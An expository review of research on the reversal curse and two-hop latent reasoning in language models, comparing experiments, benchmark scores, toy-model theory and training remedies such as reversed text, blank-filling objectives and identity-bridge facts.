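*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) tested the celebrity questions on models that its researchers had pretrained themselves. Every model did poorly, but scores varied with how the researchers reversed the text they added to the pretraining data. When they reversed most of it word by word but kept names intact in 5% of it, the model's best score for naming the celebrity from the parent was 10.4%. When they reversed it token by token, the best score was 3.9%. Both models scored at most 3.8% when naming the parent from the celebrity. The parents were equally obscure for both models, so obscurity can't explain why one did better.

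Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, used only the reverse questions, to reliably elicit wrong answers. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Olmo 2 7B, and the last two gave too few usable correct answers to build a training set. This shows that reversed celebrity questions remained difficult for small models, but without the forward questions, the results don't measure the gap in accuracy between the two directions.

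Yang and Jia also looked at wrong answers that the model contradicted when asked about the person it had named. Llama retracted about 15% of these answers without being prompted, Qwen 3% and Olmo 1.5%. So even if a model has the facts to rule out a wrong child, it rarely uses them unless the prompt leads it to check.

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* creates its family relations by pairing real names at random. The relations are therefore invented, so this is not another repeat using real facts, although the paper calls these real-world tasks.

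The closest equivalent to the celebrity test on recent models is the Wikipedia test by Calderon and colleagues. It avoids two of the celebrity test's weaknesses, because every question had a single correct answer and rewording the questions made no significant difference in any of 104 statistical comparisons.

Selection also affects these results, though less severely, because the scores cover only facts that the model could complete in their original context, which is a forward task. For GPT-5, this can't explain the whole gap between direct and reverse questions. The strongest models could complete 95–98% of the facts. Even if GPT-5 had missed 5%, and would have answered all the reverse questions about those facts but none of the direct ones, its score would fall from 82.9% to about 79% on direct questions and rise from 74% to about 75% on reverse ones. The smallest model in the study,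 Gemma 3 1B, failed to store 85% of the facts, so its scores cover only a small and unusual selection of them.

GPT-5's gap of 9 percentage points is much smaller than GPT-4's gap on celebrities, but this doesn't show that newer models have overcome the problem. Berglund and colleagues' pairs combine very famous people with mostly obscure ones, while the Wikipedia facts cover all kinds of subjects. Measuring any improvement would require asking both models the same questions.

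### When the training data is unknown

Reversed questions about real people can show that a model's answers depend on which end of a fact the question starts from, which is useful to anyone who relies on the model. But the reversal curse is defined for facts the model learned in only one order, and these questions can't establish that, so neither a right nor a wrong answer shows whether the model can infer one direction from the other.

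Open training data would allow a much better test. Berglund and colleagues point to earlier research that located the mentions of each entity in the pretraining data of two open models, GPT-J and Bloom. With such a record, a researcher could compare natural facts that appear in the data in only one order with facts that appear equally often but in both orders, provided the names in the two groups were about equally common. If the model could answer reverse questions only about the second group, fame would no longer be a plausible explanation, and the test would show the reversal curse in facts learned in ordinary pretraining.

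## Two-hop questions about real facts

The training data is usually unknown for two-hop questions about real facts, as it is for reversed questions about celebrities. This mostly casts doubt on models' successes on two-hop questions, which may come from shortcuts, whereas for reversal it mostly casts doubt on the failures.

### The compositionality gap

Researchers noticed the failure well before the experiments with invented couples. In *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022), Press, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-3 models two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts, and also asked about each underlying fact separately. The models often knew both facts and still got the two-hop question wrong. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines the compositionality gap as the proportion of examples where this happens.

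The size of the gap depends on what the proportion is a proportion of. Suppose a researcher asks two models the same 1,000 two-hop questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Knows both facts | 200 | 800 |
| Knows both facts but gets the two-hop question wrong | 100 | 320 |
| Gap as a share of all questions | 10% | 32% |
| Gap as a share of questions where it knows both facts | 50% | 40% |

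Model B is better at combining facts, but it has the larger gap as a share of all the questions because it recalls more facts. Press and colleagues measured the gap as a share of the questions for which the model recalled both facts. On that measure, the gap stayed at roughly 40% as GPT-3 got larger, so bigger models recalled more facts but were no better at combining them.

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* confirms the gap in newer models, including some from the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families. Its tasks include giving the birth year of a book's author and the capital of the country a park is in.

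The gap measures only failures, so it can't reveal how a model reached its correct answers.

### Looking for the bridge entity

Looking for the bridge entity inside a model is one way to find out how the model reached its answer. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues did this in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), using prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. They built 45,595 prompts of 52 types from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and tested three sizes of Llama 2.

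For the first hop, they took the model's internal state at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'" and decoded it as if it came from the last layer, which gave a probability for the first token of Stevie Wonder's name. They then changed the phrase so that it no longer described him, and checked whether the original phrase had given that token a higher probability. If the change made no difference, the original phrase would give the higher probability half the time.

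In the smallest model, "the singer of 'Superstition'" made Stevie Wonder's name more likely than a phrase with a different song ("the singer of 'Thriller'") up to 71% of the time, and more likely than one with a different relation ("a plagiarist of 'Superstition'") up to 63% of the time. These rates were higher in larger models. The comparison with a different relation is more convincing, despite its lower score, because both phrases contain the song title. Texts that mention "Superstition" very often mention Stevie Wonder, so the title alone could make his name more likely.

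The 71% is also less useful to the model than it looks, because it comes from the last layer. The score there is just the probability that the model would write "Stevie" next, and the model has no layers left in which to look up his mother.

For the second hop, Yang and colleagues altered the model's internal state to make Stevie Wonder's name more probable, then checked whether its predictions moved closer to those it makes for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The predictions moved closer in about 60% of cases, against 50% by chance. Both hops showed the expected effect in about 40% of cases, against 25% by chance.

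That 40% average is weaker evidence of a connected chain than it may seem, because two unrelated effects would produce about the same result. If the first hop works for 70% of prompts and the second works independently for 60%, both will work for 42%.

Results varied a lot between question types, however. For up to 23% of the types, both hops worked in more than 80% of the prompts. Larger models were clearly better than smaller ones at the first hop but about the same at the second.

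Yang and colleagues note that they looked for a narrow version of two-hop reasoning and may have missed reasoning spread over several layers and tokens, so their figures could be too low. They also acknowledge that the pathway they found may not be what mainly determines the answer, since a model could be able to reach the answer through Stevie Wonder but still use a shortcut.

### Removing the shortcuts

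Several of the same researchers dealt with shortcuts in their next study, *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* One example question is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States. A model could link her name directly to the United States, or guess the United States because it is a common answer to questions about countries.

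The researchers excluded questions whose first and last entities might have appeared together in a training text. They also removed questions that a model could answer by guessing or from a partial match, such as when a person's surname suggests their country. They then scored each model only on questions for which it could recall both facts.

The results depended heavily on the type of bridge entity. The best models answered about 80% of the questions correctly when the bridge entity was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year. Evans's question about the Nobel laureate from the year Taylor Swift was born has a year as its bridge entity, a type on which models did especially badly.

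With a spread this wide, an overall score mostly reflects the mix of questions. The two-hop curse would seem hardly to exist for natural facts if a test had only country questions, and nearly complete if it had only year questions.

It is unclear why countries are so much easier. A country is the answer to many questions and the subject of many others, which fits the suggestion that a bridge entity has to appear in many facts in both roles. But years also appear in very many texts, so frequency alone can't explain the difference.

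The exclusions may miss some shortcuts, because nobody outside the companies can search the full training data of a commercial model. They could also make the remaining questions unusually hard, because two entities that never appear together may be more obscure than average.

### Up to four hops

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, reported the scores that most changed the debate. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (January 2026), he limited shortcuts by chaining facts that have no natural connection. One question asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86 and element 86 is radon, but hardly anyone would have a reason to write about the two together. The answers also vary enough across questions that a model can't score well by always guessing the same one.

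Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-hop questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 answered 31%, and the much older GPT-4 answered 9.7%. On three-hop questions, they scored 34%, 7% and 3.9%. With four hops, every model scored at or near chance.

Greenblatt helped the two leading models by adding filler text, a long count up from 1, to the prompt after the question. Without this filler, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two-hop questions and Opus 4 scored 17%.

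Filler text contains no facts or intermediate steps, so the model is still using latent reasoning as this debate defines it. The filler gives the model more positions at which to compute before it answers. But each position still passes through the same number of layers, so the model gets more attempts at a chain of lookups without being able to fit a longer chain. The scores without filler are the better guide to how a model performs in ordinary use.

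If Gemini 3 Pro completes the step from one fact to the next 60% of the time, and each step is equally hard, it should correctly answer 36% of three-hop questions and 22% of four-hop questions. Its three-hop score of 34% is close to that prediction, but its four-hop score is far below 22%. Unless the four-hop questions involve harder facts, the drop looks more like a limit on how many lookups the model can fit into one pass through its layers than a constant risk of failure at each step.

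Greenblatt gives two main caveats. His questions cover a limited range of facts, so the scores might not carry over to other kinds of question. He also could not be sure that Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning was fully off, because Google provides no setting to turn it off. He used a workaround and counted any reply that came back with reasoning as wrong, but the model might sometimes have reasoned without the service reporting it. The workaround could also have lowered the score by putting the model in an unusual situation.

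Users can switch reasoning off in Opus 4, so the doubt about hidden reasoning doesn't apply to it. Its score of 31%, or 17% without filler, is therefore the safer evidence that a model can combine natural facts in this way. If the workaround worked, Gemini's 60% is the better estimate of how far the ability had developed.

### Models from later in 2026

Researchers can be more certain that reasoning is off in open models, because they can run the models directly. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open models with reasoning off and reported detailed results on real facts for three, from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families. Each question chains one to six Wikidata facts about popular entities. For example, one question is what year the director of *Jaws* was born. They dropped any chain containing a fact that a model couldn't supply.

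| Facts to combine | Facts only in the model's memory | Facts only in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37–64% | 100% |
| 3 | not stated | at least 94% |
| 4 or more | at most 12% | falls steadily, to 4–29% at six facts |

The prompt version replaced every name with an invented one, so the models couldn't answer from memory, and mixed in 16 other chains of the same kind. The comparison shows that the models understood the questions and could follow a short chain, but had difficulty following it through facts stored in their weights.

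Models can also struggle to combine facts given in a prompt. Detkov and colleagues gave three models a list of connections in a random network. The models named a direct neighbor of a given point almost every time, but they named a point exactly two steps away only 9–40% of the time. A random guess would be right about 14% of the time. This task is harder than following a chain of facts because the model has to rule out direct neighbors and the links have no labels such as "director".

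The range of 37–64% is similar to Gemini 3 Pro's scores, but the guard against shortcuts is weaker. Detkov and colleagues removed any chain in which Wikidata directly linked two non-adjacent entities, but such entities in the remaining chains could still have appeared together in the training text. There is no reason for Wikidata to link *Jaws* directly to the year 1946, for example, but many articles about the film could mention when Steven Spielberg was born. The popularity of the entities makes such overlaps more likely.

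For the newest commercial models, the evidence is more informal. One researcher wrote 24 prompts for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, told the models to answer immediately, and checked that OpenAI's service reported no reasoning tokens. Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24. Four of them ask for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one after whom a capital city's airport is named, and the prompts differ in how they identify the city:

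| How the prompt identifies the city | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, on the longest river through Albert Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

Each row adds a step to the one above, and Astra's accuracy falls as the chain gets longer. Most surnames have between four and ten letters, so a random guess in that range would be right about one time in seven. Guessing could therefore explain most of the 20% in the last row, but not most of the 62% or 70%.

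The percentages come from asking the same question 20 or 50 times, so they measure how consistently Astra answers these four questions, not how many questions of this kind it can answer. All four have the same answer, so a model that happened to favor that answer would do well on all of them. If that explained Astra's score, though, the score should not fall as the chain gets longer.

The researcher suspects that Astra's design is part of the reason. He describes Astra as a looped transformer, in which information passes through the same layers more than once. Such a model could retrieve the bridge entity on one pass and use it on the next, even if the layers store the two facts in the wrong order for a single pass. If he is right, we can infer little from Astra's results about the limits of transformers without loops, including those in the experiments with invented facts.

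*Astra can do a concerning amount with no chain of thought* describes a separate set of reasoning tasks on which Astra's odds of success were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. If Fable solved a task half the time, those odds would put Astra at about 90%. Astra could also do 7.2 arithmetic steps in sequence without writing anything down, compared with 4.1 for its nearest rivals. According to the post, the research relied heavily on language models and the exact numbers depend on the author's choices. The arithmetic result supports the claim that Astra can do longer latent reasoning, but it isn't a two-hop score because arithmetic doesn't require combining facts from training.

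### Seen together or stored twice

Whether these scores refute the two-hop curse depends partly on why natural facts are easier than invented ones. The two common explanations have different implications.

*Lessons from studying two-hop latent reasoning* warns that the facts may have appeared together in pretraining. If so, the success would be spurious and would not be evidence against the two-hop curse.

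Alternatively, if a fact appears hundreds of times in the pretraining data, the model may store it in both its early and late layers, so that it can use the fact in either hop. A model that answers this way is combining facts. This would also explain why the same model fails on two invented facts that it was fine-tuned on only briefly.

Shared documents are a poor explanation for Greenblatt's results. The number of possible chains multiplies with every hop, so no training set could contain more than a small fraction of the three-hop combinations, and getting a third of them right by accident is unlikely. The same reasoning applies to the made-up questions for Astra. A model may still have seen part of a chain in one document and skipped a step, but it would have to combine that part with the rest.

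*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) compares natural and taught facts more directly by changing one fact in a chain of real ones. For example, the model might know that a person is a citizen of one country, and Shi fine-tunes it to say that she is now a citizen of Japan. The test question asks for the head of state of her country. Unlike Hay in the couples experiment, the bridge entity is real before and after the change, and the model already knows the second fact.

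Shi tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 213 questions of this kind. Using their original knowledge, the models answered 51–55% correctly. After fine-tuning on the new fact, they could state it 97–100% of the time, but all three answered only about 30% of the two-hop questions correctly. Of the questions a model had answered correctly before fine-tuning, it answered only about a third correctly afterward. Between 25% and 56% of the wrong answers were the bridge entity, such as "Japan" when the question asked for a person, as if the model had stopped after the first hop.

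These results show that when the first hop is newly taught, already knowing the bridge entity and the second fact is not enough for a model to answer the two-hop question. But they don't prove that the models were combining facts before fine-tuning. A famous person's name often appears near the name of their country's leader, and that shortcut no longer helps after fine-tuning on a false nationality. The old nationality may also interfere with the new one, which would not happen with an invented person.

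Another of Shi's results makes shortcuts a less likely explanation for the higher score. Shi's training method, Legible, teaches the new fact and also brings the model's internal state for a phrase such as "her country of citizenship" closer to its state when it reads "Japan" in a neutral sentence. Models trained this way answered 62–71% of the two-hop questions, more than they did using their own knowledge. The method uses no two-hop examples, and no training text links the person to Japan's head of state.

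Shi taught each new fact to a fresh copy of the model, which raises a version of the single-name problem from Mayne's experiment. A copy trained intensively on Japan might give Japan's head of state whoever the question is about. There was some spillover of this sort. Of the similar facts about other subjects that the models had originally answered correctly, they still got only 46–66% right after Legible. But ordinary fine-tuning did more damage, leaving 26–42% correct, and it produced far fewer correct two-hop answers. So a general drift toward the new country can't easily explain why Legible did better. Asking for the head of state of other people's countries would test this more directly.

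Together with Greenblatt's scores, this is more evidence against the impossibility claim, which the experiments with one invented fact had already refuted. The failure on two invented facts still stands, since none of these tests repeats that experiment. On real facts, the word "curse" fits GPT-4's results much better than Gemini 3 Pro's.

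## Why order matters: training from scratch, other training objectives and theory

Tests on finished models can show that the order in which a fact is stated matters, but not why. The cause could be the data, if the training text gives most facts in only one order. It could be the training objective, since a model trained on next-token prediction learns to predict each token only from the text before it. Or it could be the architecture, meaning how a transformer stores what it learns. To separate these possible causes, researchers have trained models from scratch, replaced next-token prediction with other objectives, and worked out how training changes the weights of very small models.

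### One step of training

Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of four names. It is trained on two married couples, "Alice Bob" and "Carol Dan", always with the wife first. The model stores one score for each ordered pair of names. To predict the next name, it takes the four scores for pairs that start with the name it has just read and converts them into probabilities. All the scores start at zero, so every name starts with a probability of 25%.

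After one training step on each couple, with a step size of 1, the scores are:

| Name to predict | After Alice | After Carol | After Bob | After Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Carol | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Dan | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

The probability of Bob after Alice has risen from 25% to 48%, and more training would take it towards 100%. The probability of Alice after Bob is still 25%. Training did not change Bob's column because the model uses it only to predict what follows Bob, and nothing followed Bob in the training text. In real text, something such as a full stop does follow Bob, but training on the full stop lowers the scores of all the names, including Alice's.

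*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* proves that in the two-token case, with enough training, the forward probability approaches 1 while the reverse probability stays at one divided by the vocabulary size. The proof adapts an earlier one by Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), who studied a one-layer transformer trained on sequences of an entity, a relation and another entity. They call the effect weight asymmetry, because training strengthens the weight from A to B without strengthening the one from B to A.

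The proof works only if the text names each couple in a single order, the objective rewards only predicting what comes next, and the model stores the link from Alice to Bob separately from the link from Bob to Alice.

### The identity bridge

A larger model could fit the forward facts in many ways, including some that happen to encode the reversed links too. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* examines which of these solutions training produces. It uses a one-layer transformer that takes an entity and a relation, such as "Bob" and "wife", and scores each possible answer by adding a score from the entity to a score from the relation.

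The theorem covers a model trained only on who each woman's husband is. When asked for Bob's wife, this model gives Alice exactly the same score as every other wife. It may have learned that the answer is a wife, but not which one. The paper describes the top right block of the table of scores, which holds the links from husbands to wives, as zero, though the proof shows only that each husband's scores for the wives are equal. Berglund and colleagues measured a similar tie in GPT-3.

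Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, tends to find weights with a small nuclear norm, a measure of a matrix's size that is low when a few simple patterns account for the whole matrix. Filling in the reversed links would increase the norm without improving any prediction in training, so they stay empty.

The identity bridge changes this by adding facts that link each person to themselves, such as "The name of Bob is Bob". They contain no information about who is married to whom. A simplified version with a single couple shows why they could still matter. Suppose the model needs a score of 1 for Bob after Alice, and x is the score for Alice after Bob. With identity facts, it also needs a score of 1 for Alice after Alice and for Bob after Bob. The nuclear norm of the resulting two-by-two matrix is:

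| x (Alice after Bob) | Forward fact only | Forward fact and identity facts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.24 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 2.06 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

With only the forward fact, the smallest matrix has no reversed link. Adding the identity facts produces a full reversed link, because four equal scores form a single pattern in which Alice and Bob belong together. The relation then determines which of the two to name. The full theorem has more conditions than this example, but it also shows that, with the identity facts, the correct wife gets a higher score than any other answer.

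The proof also assumes that the model represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband". The researchers justify this as an idealized version of what pretraining teaches. So the theorem explains how a model that already understands the inverse relation could apply it to a new couple, but not how it would learn that relation.

In the one-layer model with ten couples, the method solved every reversed question. The 1-billion-parameter Llama reached only about 50%, and several conditions had to be right:

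- The plain wording, "The name of Alice is Alice", didn't work at all. The researchers had to write "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" instead, and the best result came from repeating each forward fact six times.
- Short names worked much better than long ones. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the names were one-token numbers, about 50% for two-token names and 10% for three-token names.
- Accuracy depended on weight decay, a setting that pulls the weights towards zero during training. It was 12% at a value of 0.15, 55% at 0.30 and 33% at 0.45.

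The model also learned a shortcut, which was to repeat a name from the question. Within a few steps of training, it answered nearly every question about Bob's wife with "Bob". This behavior mostly disappeared within 200 steps but then slowly returned. The researchers attribute the gap between 50% and 100% to it.

### A hundred thousand biographies

The commenter Max H predicted that order would matter much less for facts in a model's pretraining data. Allen-Zhu and Li, who discovered the reversal failure independently of Berglund and colleagues, ran an experiment directly relevant to this prediction. They invented 100,000 people, gave each a biography that began with the person's full name, and trained language models from scratch on the biographies. They then gave the models details from a biography and asked for the name.

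*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, which Allen-Zhu co-wrote, repeats this experiment. The training data mixed the biographies with questions and answers about half of the people, and the test covered the other half. Given all six details about a person, a model trained in the ordinary way never produced the right full name. This was true both for biographies built from sentence templates and for those a language model wrote more freely.

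This is strong evidence against Max H's prediction, because these models learned the facts in pretraining and had no earlier training to overcome. But every biography put the name first, and far fewer facts appear in only one order in ordinary pretraining, so the result doesn't show how common the problem is there.

### Filling in blanks

If next-token prediction causes the reversal curse, training with a different objective should reduce it. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* with GLM, a language model that can learn either by predicting the next token or by filling in a blank using the text on both sides. They fine-tuned it on the name-first facts about invented celebrities and then asked it for the names.

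Llama can't normally learn by filling in blanks, so the team also developed BICO, a training method that lets the model use text on both sides of a blank. At test time, the model processes text from left to right again. The table shows exact-match accuracy on the reversed questions.

| Model | Next-token prediction | Filling in blanks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM, 2 billion parameters | 0% | 88% |
| GLM, 10 billion parameters | 0% | 74% |
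| Llama, 7 billion parameters | 0% | 68% (BICO) |
| Llama, 13 billion parameters | 0% | 72% (BICO) |

The GLM comparison is the most informative because it changes only the fine-tuning objective and keeps the model, facts and questions the same. After fine-tuning on the same one-sided facts, the model scores 0% or 88% depending on what it was trained to predict, so the data can't be the whole explanation.

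Neither GLM nor Llama improved much on description-first facts, where the reversed question gives a name and asks for a description. BICO made the right description more probable, but exact-match accuracy hardly changed. Lv and colleagues suggest that a name can have many true descriptions, so the expected answer is ambiguous. Lin and colleagues saw the same asymmetry in Llama 2 but attributed it to models' tendency to start from names.

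On more practical tasks, BICO's advantage was small. After training on worked solutions to school math problems, Llama solved 6.5% of problems that gave the answer and asked for a missing number, compared with 5.3% after next-token training. The team also trained Llama on 100 translations from Chinese to English and tested it in the other direction. Accuracy was 51% before training, 63% after next-token training and 69% after BICO. The gain from next-token training may reflect extra practice with the Chinese words, but the test has no control to separate this from real reversal.

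One report conflicts with these results. According to *Reverse Training*, Allen-Zhu and Li found that BERT, an older blank-filling model, still showed the curse. But Coda-Forno and colleagues got their 86.4% on the celebrity facts with a version of BERT. Their training data included other celebrities' facts in both orders, which may have helped. Each of their facts was also a single sentence, which is much easier to reverse than a biography with six details.

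### Reversing the text

The simplest repair, which commenters proposed when the curse was first announced, is to train on reversed text as well as the original. *Reverse Training* tests several ways of reversing the text. One reverses the order of all the words, so "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" becomes "Pfeiffer Lee Mary". Another reverses the word order but keeps names intact, and a third cuts the text into random chunks and reverses the order of the chunks.

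In the biography experiment, the choice of method had dramatic effects. These are the scores for the template biographies:

| Reversed text added to training | Full name from all six details | Last name from all six details | Full name from birth date alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Word by word | 0.0% | 99.3% | 0.0% |
| Names kept intact | 99.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Random chunks of up to 25 tokens | 99.8% | 1.1% | 0.0% |

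Each method's successes and failures follow closely from what it trained the model to write. Word-by-word reversal puts the last name before the first name, so the model can supply a last name but not a full name in the normal order. If names stay intact, the model learns to write the last name only after the first, and it fails when asked for the last name alone. With both methods, the name comes at the end of the reversed biography, so the model learns to produce it from all the other details together and can't produce it from a birth date alone. Some of the 100,000 people probably share a birth date, which limits the best possible score but can't explain a score of zero.

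The same pattern appears with the invented celebrities. After ordinary fine-tuning, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored 0% on reversed name-first facts and 4% on reversed description-first facts. Adding reversed text with names intact raised these scores to 89.7% and 6%. Adding text reversed in random chunks instead raised them to 99% and 70%, probably because a chunk of up to 25 tokens can hold a whole description.

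The method also works in pretraining, though the evidence is weaker. A model trained on 1 trillion tokens in both directions scored 10.4% at naming real celebrities from their parents. A model trained normally on the same text scored 3.2%, and one trained normally on twice as much text scored 3.9%. But that last model also scored 3.9% at naming the parent from the celebrity, so there was no gap between the directions for the method to close. The model probably knew too few of these families for the test to show a gap.

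Reversed text takes up computing power that could go to new text. On nine standard benchmarks, the model trained on text reversed in random chunks averaged 48.8%, compared with 47.5% for normal training on the same text and 49.4% for normal training on twice as much text. The method might therefore help developers who are short of text, but if computing power is the limit, they would do slightly better with normal training on new text.

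### Why filling in blanks carries over

*A Theoretical Analysis* points out that seeing both sides of a blank doesn't fully explain why blank-filling models can reverse facts. From the sentence "A is B", such a model learns to complete "[blank] is B" with A. But the reversed question is "B is [blank]", and the model was never trained with B before the blank.

The paper studies masked diffusion models, which begin with a text made entirely of blanks and fill them in over several rounds. In a one-layer version, the support that a clue B gives to an answer A is the product of two numbers:

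support for A from B = α × Y(A, B)

Y(A, B) is a stored weight that links B to A, as in the table of couples. The attention weight α measures how much the model uses B to fill the blank. If the model encodes position only in α, Y(A, B) is the same whether B comes before or after the blank. Hiding Alice in "Alice Bob" trains the model to predict Alice from Bob. This raises the score in Bob's column that left-to-right training leaves at zero. The model can then reuse that score when Bob comes first, if it still attends enough to Bob.

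The researchers tested this by training one-layer models on pairs of letters in one order, with meaningless filler around them. With sequences of ten tokens, the masked diffusion model answered 99.3% of forward questions and 43.1% of reversed ones. A left-to-right model scored 99.8% and 0%. They then changed how the masked diffusion model encoded position:

| Position encoding | How position enters | Forward | Reverse |
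|---|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute | Added to each token's own vector | 98.3% | 11.5% |
| RoPE | Changes attention by rotating vectors | 99.3% | 43.1% |
| ALiBi | Changes attention by a fixed amount for each distance | 99.7% | 99.8% |

All three models had the same objective and data, so here the architecture determined how much of the learning carried over. The ranking fits the theory, since absolute encoding makes the stored weight depend on position, while ALiBi changes neither the stored weight nor how the blank matches the clue. The researchers warn that ALiBi could be worse on other tasks, especially those where order should matter.

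Larger models show the same contrast between objectives. LLaDA and Dream are masked diffusion models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. After fine-tuning in one direction on T-REx, a set of facts that each link an entity to a description, LLaDA scored 92.3% forward and 81.5% in reverse, and Dream scored 83% and 35%. Three left-to-right models, including the recent reasoning model Qwen 3.5, scored at least 87% forward and at most 2.8% in reverse. Dream may have done worse than LLaDA because its developers converted it from a left-to-right model.

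### What the model has to predict

Coda-Forno and colleagues tested which part of blank-filling enables reversal. They repeated the training with the single change of never blanking out the source, their term for the entity that comes first in the trained fact, which is what a reversed question asks for. Reversal accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets where they could run the test, including the celebrity facts. The models still saw text on both sides of the other blanks, so this context doesn't help with reversal unless the model also has to predict the source.

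The researchers also trained Gemma, a left-to-right model, with a modified form of next-token prediction. Before each sentence, they placed a copy with a blank in it, and they trained the model to predict only the full sentence. In effect, they gave the model the information that somebody directed "A Journey Through Time" and trained it to write that Daphne Barrington did. This raised its accuracy on reversed celebrity questions from near zero to 45%.

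A left-to-right architecture can therefore answer in the reverse direction after suitable training. But Evans's point about longer passages applies here too, because each training example now contains the reverse order, with the film mentioned before the director.

For models that fill in blanks directly, predicting the source was necessary but not always enough. The researchers trained several such models on a made-up dataset of entities and relations, varying which parts of each fact they hid. The models succeeded consistently only if the researchers hid the source in some training examples and the target in others. This supports the warning in *A Theoretical Analysis* that learning to predict A from B in one arrangement doesn't guarantee success in the other.

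The researchers had already found that the internal states for a fact and its reverse are far apart, but the same change could still lead from every fact to its reverse. To check, they subtracted the state for each reversed fact from the state for the original, and trained a simple classifier to distinguish these differences from the differences between two separate facts. For the left-to-right model trained with blanks, the classifier could not distinguish reversals from pairs of unrelated facts. For BERT, it mostly confused reversals with pairs of facts about the same source.

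This suggests that the models store the two directions separately. But the classifier could detect only linear relationships, so a nonlinear rule might still connect them.

### Generalization or extra supervision

Whether these repairs overcome the curse or avoid it depends on how much the model still has to infer. Reversed text leaves very little to infer, because the training data already contains the link from B to A for every fact. The biography scores also closely track which words the model practiced writing after which others.

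Filling in blanks requires the model to generalize more, because the training text stays in its original order. The model practices producing A from B and then has to do so when the sentence is arranged differently. The large effect of position encoding confirms that this is real generalization, but only across positions. The model still has to practice the B-to-A link for each fact.

The identity bridge is harder to classify. No training sentence puts Bob before Alice, and "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" would be true whoever her husband was. But if the model represents "Alice's husband" much as it represents Bob, this sentence trains it to produce "Alice" from a representation close to Bob's. This would explain why the version without the word "husband" failed, and would fit the finding that models need training in predicting the source. The method comes closer to generalization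 than reversed text does, though someone still has to write such a sentence for every couple.

A stricter test teaches a model many facts in both orders, then checks whether it can reverse a new fact learned in only one order. A child can do this after hearing about a few dozen marriages. *Reverse Training* includes such a test with made-up code words. A model was trained from scratch on every pair in the forward order and half of them in reverse as well, and scored 0% on reversing the other half. Berglund and colleagues had found the same in fine-tuning, where adding facts about other celebrities in both orders made no difference.

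### The binding problem

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, report that an ordinary transformer can pass this stricter test. They trained models from scratch on facts about made-up entities, using six relations and their inverses. For five-eighths of the entities, the training data included every fact in both directions. For the rest, it included each fact in one randomly chosen direction, and they tested the models on the other.

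They represented each entity and each relation by a single learned vector instead of a name made of words. The models were standard left-to-right transformers that learned to predict the second entity from the first entity and the relation. They scored the models by mean reciprocal rank, the average of one divided by the correct answer's position in the model's ranking. It is 1 if the correct answer always comes first and close to 0 for guesses among thousands of entities. The models scored between 0.81 and 0.98, even with only one layer.

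These scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers trained for 3 million steps and reported the best test result from any point in training. But even 0.81 is far above chance, and no model was trained on the tested link in the direction of the question. These results refute the impossibility claim for autoregressive transformers, at least when each entity is a single vector.

It also seems to contradict the theorem about weight asymmetry. A likely explanation is that the theorem treats the link from Alice to Bob and the link from Bob to Alice as separate numbers. If the same vector represents Bob in both the model's input and its output, then learning that Alice's husband is Bob changes that vector, which also affects questions that start from Bob. The model can then learn how to use this connection from the many facts given in both directions.

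When Wang and Sun gave the entities two-token names, like a first and last name, accuracy fell to 0%. Changing the number of layers didn't help. Using the same vector for each token as input and output didn't help either, presumably because this ties the input and output representations of each token, not those of the person the tokens name.

They conclude that the curse is a case of the binding problem, a long-standing question in cognitive science about how a brain or a network combines scattered information into a single concept. They propose two causes. The first is that the model represents Bob inconsistently, one way in its lower layers, when it reads his name, and another way in its upper layers, when it is about to write the name. Grosse and colleagues had suggested much the same division.

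The second cause is entanglement between similar names. A transformer can't update its concept of a person directly. It has to change the weights that turn the name into the concept, and other names use those weights too. Suppose two people, a and b, appear in the same training step. If the vectors α and β describe which units in a layer respond to each name, the change in the representation of a is

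Δa = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(α·β) ∂L/∂b

where η is the step size and L is the loss. The first term is the change that training intends for a. The second is a change intended for b, which affects a in proportion to the overlap α·β. If the names have no units in common, the overlap is zero and the second term disappears. If α and β each have length 1 and an overlap of 0.5, half of every change meant for b also applies to a.

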